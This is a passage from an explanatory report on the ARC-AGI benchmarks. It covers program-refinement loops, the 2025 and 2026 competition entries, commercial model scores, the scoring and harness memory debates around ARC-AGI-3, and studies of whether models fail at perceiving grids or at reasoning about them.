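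OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, but the result doesn't show how well o3 would have done without that training. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting. Both versions scored far higher than any base language model had, but the released one still scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

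### Propose, check, revise

The methods that made progress on ARC-AGI-2 during 2025 shared a structure that *ARC Prize 2025* calls the refinement loop. The system proposes a solution, checks it against the demonstrations, then revises and rechecks it, often many times. Test-time training is also a refinement loop, but it revises the model's weights instead of a written program.

On the row-filling puzzle, a system's first program might extend the coloured cell to the right-hand edge. This passes the first demonstration, where the red cell is already at the left edge, but fails the second, where it leaves the two cells to the left of the blue one black instead of turning them blue. The mismatch suggests how to revise the program, and a second version that extends the colour in both directions passes all three demonstrations. A sample trace in *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* follows the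 same pattern. The model writes a function that fails a check on the first demonstration, raises the possibility that the rule involves gravity, and then writes a function that passes.

Two entries that won awards in 2025 ran such loops. Jeremy Berman's system wrote its candidate rules in English, while Eric Pang's wrote them in Python and built up a library of useful pieces. A third, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, also trained its language model on records of its own searches to improve its later proposals. According to ARC Prize, this brought open-source program-writing systems up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

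The company Poetiq built a solver that runs commercial models in a loop. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the model writes code for a puzzle, and the solver runs the code, checks it and fixes errors. It then combines several independent runs. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the solver raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Poetiq later reported 75% on the public set with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 a puzzle. One observer objected that the solver is specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq replied that only the solver is specialised, not the larger system that produced it.

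Reasoning models do some of this revising by themselves. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes reasoning text from Claude Opus 4.5 that points out a possible violation of one of the puzzle's constraints and then proposes looking for other arrangements. The amount of reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro reached the answer with 96 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

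### The 2025 competition

Entrants to the competition could not use commercial models and had a computing budget of about $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%, and nobody else reached 7%.

NVARC consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who work at the chipmaker Nvidia. They started with a language model of 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by commercial standards. According to Nvidia, they fine-tuned it for the task. They trained it on a very large number of synthetic puzzles, then used the ARChitects' 2024 method to train it further on each test puzzle.

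The ARChitects came second with a new design, a masked-diffusion model, which starts with a blank output grid and fills it in over several passes. It can correct a cell that no longer fits, which a model writing one cell after another can't do.

Test-time training also worked on the harder puzzles, but less than half as well as on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation concluded at the time that engineering had become the main obstacle to improving accuracy on such puzzles, and that doing so efficiently would take new scientific ideas.

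### Networks that have never read a word

Some of the most interesting entries of 2025 were tiny networks trained only on coloured grids, without any text.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as NVARC's language model. It works with the puzzle, its current draft of the answer, and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratch paper several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the scratch paper to rewrite the draft. Training compares each draft with the correct answer, so the network learns to improve a draft and doesn't have to produce the answer in one go.

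On the row-filling puzzle, an early draft might colour only the cells next to the yellow one, and later rounds might extend the colour to the edges. The network never outputs an explicit rule. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde reached almost the same scores, 44% and 7%, with a small transformer. Vakde trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using the training puzzles and the demonstrations from the public evaluation puzzles. The whole run cost 67 cents. Each puzzle has its own learned label, a list of numbers that the network takes as input along with the grids. All the puzzles share the rest of the network, so it tends to learn what they have in common, while the label records what is specific to each puzzle.

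CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from scratch on each puzzle. Its 76,000 parameters begin at random values, and it trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC learns nothing before it sees a puzzle, and finds the rule by looking for the puzzle's shortest description. The three demonstration outputs of the row-filling puzzle contain 33 cells in total. Each cell could have any of ten colours, which takes about 3.3 bits to specify, so listing the outputs cell by cell takes about 110 bits. The rule "fill the coloured cell's row" takes only a few bits to state and, together with the inputs, determines all three outputs, so using it makes the description shorter.

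The same principle rules out needlessly complicated alternatives such as "fill the row unless the cell is yellow", because they take longer to state. The network finds a short description of everything visible in the puzzle by gradually adjusting its parameters, without trying out rules one by one. It then fills in the missing output with whatever that description implies.

CompressARC's prior knowledge is built into its design. Liao and Gu made the network treat colours as interchangeable, and treat a puzzle and its mirror image alike. These are some of the notions that Chollet's core knowledge priors are meant to cover. With only these and the demonstrations, the network found the rule for one in five ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This is good evidence that those puzzles require neither language nor long practice. Its 4% score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that the same approach is much less effective when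 rules interact.

### Commercial models in 2026

In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 without an added loop, scoring 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. An updated Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, at about $14 a puzzle. The later leaders listed in ARC Prize's *Results* made smaller improvements.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
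|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% |

GPT-6.2 led at the start of December 2026 with 95.8%, equivalent to missing about five of the 120 semi-private puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score exactly 98.5%. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, in which case the remaining 1.5% probably reflects those puzzles more than the models.

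Extra reasoning matters less at this level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its High setting and 90.4% at Max, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both. Of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Opus 5 failed eleven at High and six at Max. It solved three of those six at High, so some of the difference between settings is due to chance.

Not all new models score high. Reflection's Beam 1.0, tested in October 2026, scored 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%. Nvidia researchers had reached 24% a year earlier with a 4-billion-parameter model specialised for these puzzles.

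### The offline systems of December 2026

Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so outsiders can't inspect how they solve a puzzle or be sure how much computation they use. The competition avoids both problems. In 2026 the goal was 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, that was the last year the foundation would use them for an official contest.

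When the foundation released its results on 4 December, Faisal reported that four teams had passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the system ran offline and earned this score on the hidden part of the test.

Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* describes an offline system that scored 87.22% on the live leaderboard, which is separate from the final private ranking. Several copies of a language model work on a puzzle independently, each in its own workspace. Each copy writes a program to turn inputs into outputs, then runs and tests it. A refiner stage then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Fitting the demonstrations is a strong check, but two copies can find different programs that both pass it. In that case, the refiner can compare the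 programs' outputs for the test input.

Much of the work went into fitting the model, a 176-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, into the memory available in the competition. At the usual 16 bits each, the parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes, but the four graphics processors have 96 gigabytes between them. The system therefore removes some parts of the network and stores most of the rest at three bits per parameter. It also has to work quickly, since 12 hours for 240 puzzles allows an average of three minutes each.

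One of the submissions used weights trained on records of the agents at work, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, which fits the history so far. Language models that propose programs, checks that run them and loops that revise them already existed in 2024, but the proposed programs were much better by 2026.

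### A program with no neural network

While others moved to larger models, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which, like the 2020 winner, uses only explicit symbols. It looks for the program that best compresses the puzzle, for much the same reason as CompressARC. It keeps a population of candidate programs, varies the better ones and discards the worse, while hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search.

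AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. That costs $0.000035 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times less than NVARC. The score is more impressive than it looks, because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry could solve. But Nicky Case and Nora Danger could see the public puzzles while developing the program, so it might score lower on hidden ones.

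Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's published system and got 31.53% on the live leaderboard. NVARC's 24.03% comes from the private set, so the difference isn't an exact measure of what AlexNot added. They take the result as evidence that symbolic and neural methods do better together than either does alone, as would happen if the two tend to solve different puzzles. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and the 13% score would be weak support for one.

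### Where did the gains come from?

More computation per puzzle clearly helped. o3 scored about 12 points higher with 172 times the computation, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 23 points higher at 38 times the cost. But more computation can't explain most of the rise between 2025 and 2026. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles went from 24% to 91% in a year, although entrants in both years had the same limit of 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. Chen's system scored higher within that limit than Poetiq's loop had at $31 a puzzle.

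Adapting to the individual puzzle accounts for a larger share. CompressARC, which relies on almost nothing except this adaptation, scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Networks that also learn from other puzzles, but from no text, roughly doubled those scores in 2025. Faisal reports that a model of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the live ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by December 2026. This line of work was still improving but remained far behind systems built on large language models.

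That leaves prior training as the most likely source of most of the remaining gains. A refinement loop can only select and improve what its model proposes. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that, for commercial models, a loop helps only if the model already has enough knowledge of the domain. Developers may have improved their models' general reasoning, trained them on many similar grid puzzles, or both, but they rarely publish enough to tell.

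Training and adaptation are also hard to separate in principle. A reasoning model that tests a rule on the second demonstration and drops it when it fails is adapting to a new puzzle, but it learned to do this in training. Chollet's formula would count this general habit as much less of a prior than a stock of familiar grid transformations, but an ARC-AGI score doesn't distinguish the two.

The winning systems of 2026 are open source, so researchers can disable parts of them and see what is lost, as Carpenter and colleagues did with BETTERAVEN. They can remove the loop, the refiner or the reinforcement learning, but not what an underlying language model learned about grids before the competition.

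## What does the interactive ARC-AGI-3 add, and how have models done on it?

A static puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at once, and the solver always knows the answer must be an output grid. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, players have to gather the evidence themselves and work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize turned to games partly because it believed heavy training had made the static puzzles too familiar to models.

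### A game as the player meets it

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. *ARC-AGI-3* lists seven possible actions (five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell), and each game uses some of them. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. In the first tests, ARC Prize told models only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how it would handle their replies. The games have meaningless names, such as cd82 and ls20, because a descriptive name might hint at the goal.

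Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries. Later levels combine several mechanics the player has met along the way. ARC Prize required that a program pressing random keys for up to a million steps never win any of these later levels in testing. It also judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

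ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. Practice on the public games should therefore help less than it did on ARC-AGI-2, where the designers matched the sets.

ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities, and the public game cd82 needs all of them:

- **Exploration**: the player tries the actions and sees that one rotates a container and another dips it in paint.
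- **Modelling**: the player works out how these effects fit together. The container's direction determines where the paint goes.
- **Goal-setting**: the player has to guess that the pattern in the top left corner is a target to reproduce.
- **Planning and execution**: the player finds a sequence of turns and dips that produces the pattern, and changes the plan if something unexpected happens.

Of these, ARC Prize describes modelling as the ability that the static puzzles already tested.

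### Scoring by actions

A player who tries every combination of keys may eventually win a level without understanding it. ARC Prize therefore uses a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions a system takes with the median for people who completed the level. Only actions sent to the game count, so a system can think, run code or simulate moves without lowering its score.

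If people need h actions for a level and the system needs a, then:

level score = (h / a)², or 0 if the system doesn't finish the level

game score = (1 × level 1 score + 2 × level 2 score + …) / (1 + 2 + …)

The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an example with five levels, of which the system finishes three.

| Level | People's actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
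|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | – | unfinished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | – | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the system scores 15% on the game. Without the squaring, it would score 23%. If it had matched people on all three levels, it would have scored 40%.

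A system that needs fewer actions than people can score more than 1 on a level, up to a cap, and so make up for slower levels, but the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The paper's formula limits h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, for a maximum level score of about 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 1.15.

Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs 25% more actions than they do on the fourth, and needs far fewer on the fifth. It would score 100% by the formula and 95% by the text. This difference matters mainly for systems that beat people on some levels, so it hardly affects the low scores of early 2026. Under either version, a system can score 100% on a game without matching people on every level.

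To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a system that explores for a long time at first and then plays well would also miss the later levels, which carry the most weight.

OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

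### Below 1%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. The April version of the technical paper lists 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Some of the difference may be because ARC Prize changed its human baseline from the second-best person to the median person.

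Much simpler systems had scored higher on a 2025 preview of the benchmark, but the later scores aren't comparable because ARC Prize used the preview to revise the benchmark. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. ARC Prize describes it and the runner-up as searches that tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination.

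The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays of the two models on the public games, along with their written reasoning, and found three common failure patterns.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. On cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the rotating action by step 4 and the paint by step 6. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container and then dip it, and it scored zero.

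Models also mistook the games for ones they had seen in training, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, so their crystallised knowledge interfered with fluid reasoning. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the brick-breaking game Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea.

The third pattern was completing a level while misinterpreting the game's rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions. It played as if a click teleported its character, which was wrong but worked on that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

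The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept considering others. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect that governs the game, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so its examples come from a separate mode that prompted it to describe what it was doing. The replays are good evidence of what the models did, but they can't show whether poor reasoning or poor memory caused the failures, because a model that forgot its own thoughts after every move would also keep returning to the idea of Tetris.

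### The first large gains

Claude Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5%, at a cost of over $10,000. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had also changed its prompt to explicitly invite models to write notes for their next turn. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so part of any improvement over their scores may be due to the new prompt.

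In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize announced that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

Anthropic didn't explain the jump. The Decoder noted that Opus 5 was the first of these models whose developers could have known the format while building it, and suggested they might have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. This makes a broad leap in game-playing ability less likely, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained for the test.

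### What the model could remember

Five days later, OpenAI offered an explanation for Sol's low score. Its staff had been puzzled, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. They found two features of ARC Prize's harness that limited Sol's memory.

First, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. The players in Liu and colleagues' study took about 91 actions to show that they understood a mechanism, and a model that needed as many would have lost the first example by then.

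OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

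In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, with both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness keeps only the model's notes, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps its hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize published the scores on the 55 semi-private games with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
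|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to Astra's score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. At the "none" setting, Astra presumably had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting, from 35.2% to 96.7%, probably came from how the adapter keeps and summarises the history.

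News outlets, including Constantin's own, The Next Web, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement for two months.

Astra's notes help explain how it did so well with so little memory. It invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes in the order to make them. In wa30, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information. Good notes replace some of the lost memory, but only if the model recognises what will matter later when writing them.

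By December, several models showed the same gap between harnesses. This table gives scores on the semi-private games, as far as ARC Prize or Faisal reported them.

| When in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March to July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
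| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Fable 5.2 led by 11 points in the Standard harness, so the models' ranking also depends on the harness.

### Writing the game as a program

Other developers went further and let models write and run code. Many of their agents build an executable world model, which *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) defines as an agent's hypothesis about its environment, written as runnable code. For cd82, the program would predict the next grid from the current grid and an action.

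Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness of this kind, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how actions change the objects, and tests the program against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, it revises the program. Once the program works, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence of actions and play only that sequence in the real game.

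Such a program helps with memory, because the rules stay in a file even if the model loses the conversation. It also suits the scoring, because ARC Prize counts only the actions a model takes in the game itself, even if the model first tries 10,000 sequences in its own simulation.

The check is weaker than for static puzzles, though, because a program that reproduces all the recorded moves may still be wrong about an object the player hasn't touched yet. The model has to decide when to explore further, since no set of demonstrations shows that it has seen enough.

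With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves. If a model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, whereas the people in ARC Prize's study had one attempt at each game. But this advantage could hardly account for most of Sol's rise from 13.3% to 95% on the same games.

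Code and memory tools don't guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, agents scored from 5.2% to 100% on the public games. One of the weaker ones, DreamTeam, used six cooperating agents and an executable world model, and scored 38.1% for $18,000. A later agent called baseline1 also planned with a Python model of each game and scored 99.0% for $400. These agents used different language models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the software built around them.

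Public scores are also weak evidence of how well a system would play new games. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves, to show how easily a developer who has seen the games can prepare for them.

### The Duke result

ARC Prize's main evidence that harnesses don't generalise came from testing one built by a team at Duke University, which let a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. The team built it around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and ARC Prize then tested it on the whole public set, which the team had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on bp35 it scored 0% both ways.

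ARC Prize concluded that reading the grid as text could not be what held models back, since Opus 4.6 did very well on tr87 in the same format. This is convincing for tr87, but other games may be harder to read. ARC Prize also concluded that a harness built for familiar games doesn't help on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder described one of the two games as known and the other as unfamiliar.

But tr87 is not among the three games that ARC Prize says the harness was based on. If that list is complete, the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The Duke team also reports that its agent scored 50.2% on the public set, more than it could have earned from three of the 25 games alone. The agent seems to have generalised to many games, and most people also fail bp35.

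Later work by the same group supports this reading. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for the best paper in the 2026 competition with PRO-LONG, a system that lets a model search a complete record of what it saw and did. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, used this method in its own agent. It cites a finding that PRO-LONG scored about the same as Schema and a similar harness while using between a sixth and a quarter as much text. A searchable record is also far more general than a strategy for a particular game.

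Harnesses did well in the offline competition, which tests them on hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. At the halfway stage, its agent, "The Duck", ran on a 27-billion-parameter language model, small enough for a single computer, and treated each game as an interactive coding problem. The team told ARC Prize that its hand-designed tools made the agent worse. Most of the agent's gains came from better language models and the ability to look at the grid as an image.

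Frieder describes another offline system, which scored 75.56% on the live leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. Its agents test ideas in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. They don't update weights on the test games, so everything they learn about a game is in those files and the model's current context.

### Is memory part of the system?

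ARC Prize initially held that official scores should involve no harness beyond a plain interface. Ordinary people solve the games at the testing centre without any briefing or tools, and François Chollet argued that a true artificial general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific help from humans either. With a task-specific harness, the score partly measures its designers' ingenuity. A common interface also makes models from different companies comparable.

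OpenAI replied that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and ships them that way in its products. By this argument, the plain harness isn't neutral, because it removes something the model depends on. The Decoder also questioned whether the test was fair, since ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

Chollet accepted much of this. He still ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark, but he considered it fair to use general settings that are available to any customer. He acknowledged that differences between companies' settings make their models harder to compare, but he thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. It still maintains that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

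The adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down, since its notes are all it keeps between moves. That skill is useful, and models clearly differ in it, but the human baseline doesn't measure it.

The adapter may still give models an advantage, since a model can reread exact grids from many moves ago and a person can't. The advantage is clearer for agents that run code. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a PRO-LONG score reflects both the model and its tools. NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and it credits the result to the system's design as well as the model.

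### Actions and dollars

With the adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that even models able to finish the games would need much more exploration than people. The best models tended either to miss how a game worked or to play it about as efficiently as people.

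Astra didn't necessarily learn with less effort, because counting actions probably favors models. A model can think at length before every move without affecting its score. People can press a key in a fraction of a second, so trying something is often quicker for them than thinking about it. The study also paid them for completing games, not for saving actions. Some testers restarted levels to find a shorter route, but this usually increased their action counts.

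Astra cost more per game than human testers did. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 a session for about nine games, or roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. But people failed more often, completing 42% of their attempts at the public games. Each game they completed therefore cost about $35, including the $5 bonus, and Astra cost about ten times that per game.

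Neither a human tester's fee nor a model's price measures the resources needed to learn a game. The fee mostly pays for the tester's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. A model's price covers hardware and other costs as well as power. It also depends heavily on the harness. baseline1 reportedly cost $400 for 25 public games, or $16 a game, which is close to what ARC Prize paid a person to try one.

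## Do models fail at seeing rather than at reasoning?

People who play ARC-AGI-3 see at once which cells in a coloured picture belong together. In ARC Prize's tests, a model receives each frame as 4,096 numbers. Models that accept images cut them into small patches and convert each patch into numbers. Either way, the model has to identify what is in the picture before it can look for a rule, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the puzzle.

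Text is an awkward format for a grid because it keeps neighboring cells in a row together but separates neighboring cells in a column. In a grid 30 columns wide, a vertical line becomes a digit that appears once every 30 numbers. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that people would also struggle with ARC puzzles presented as text. They show one puzzle both as text and as a grid, but don't measure the difference.

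### One puzzle in three formats

Researchers can try to separate seeing from reasoning by presenting the same puzzle as a picture, as text and as a correct description in words. The first grid of the row-filling puzzle would be 000, 200, 000 as text, with 0 for black and 2 for red. The description might read "a black three-by-three grid with one red cell at the left end of the middle row". A solver that fails with the picture but succeeds with the description can evidently find the rule, and probably misread the picture. If it fails with all three, misreading the picture is unlikely to be the explanation.

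A text description of a puzzle must not give the rule away, and even a fair one makes the puzzle easier, because whoever writes it decides which features to mention. GPT-3 had the same help with the digit matrices it solved. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), a harder set of text matrices, uses the term "oracle perception" for the assumption that the solver starts with a perfect reading of the figures.

### Matrices as pictures

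The first studies of matrices as images mostly showed how far models were behind people. *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (Cohen, 2024) describes one from the University of Southern California, in which Kian Ahrabian, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues tested 24 models. According to Neuroscience News, the open-source models struggled, and the closed-source ones did better but still worse than people. Prompting models to reason step by step at most doubled their accuracy.

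In *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested models on 480 matrices designed by psychologists, each with four answer options. GPT-4o got 30% right, or 34% with step-by-step prompting. Claude 3 Opus got 21%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. People had averaged 69% in earlier research. On pictures from the RAVEN set, which have eight options, GPT-4o got 19% and people got 84%.

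Scores this close to chance can't show what went wrong, since a solver that can't see and one that can't reason would both guess. Individual examples suggest both kinds of failure. Cao and colleagues show a simple matrix in which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus recognised the basic shapes but chose the wrong continuation. In an example from *VRIQ* (2026), a model worked on one matrix for nearly six minutes, cropping the image 13 times and running a circle detector eight times. It identified that the patterns of circles grew from panel to panel, but it kept miscounting them and never found the rule.

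In a study in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues compared how AI models performed on verbal, numerical and visual questions. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that they gave 18 models a self-scoring IQ test from 1996. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern, which looks like a failure of vision.

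But no model got more than 20% on puzzles that involved finding the missing number in a sequence, and GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. Poor vision doesn't readily explain these results. The verbal and visual sections also contained different questions, and some of the verbal ones tested synonyms, which are crystallised knowledge, so the gap of 22 IQ points doesn't measure the effect of format. The two systems Petrova names, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, both date from 2023, so at least for them the study is less current than its coverage suggests.

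### The same ARC puzzle as picture and text

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) directly compared two versions of GPT-4 on puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy ARC-type puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The version that accepts images did substantially worse than the text-only version.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with reasoning models. Each solver had one attempt per puzzle. In some runs, the models could write and run Python code.

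| | Text | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

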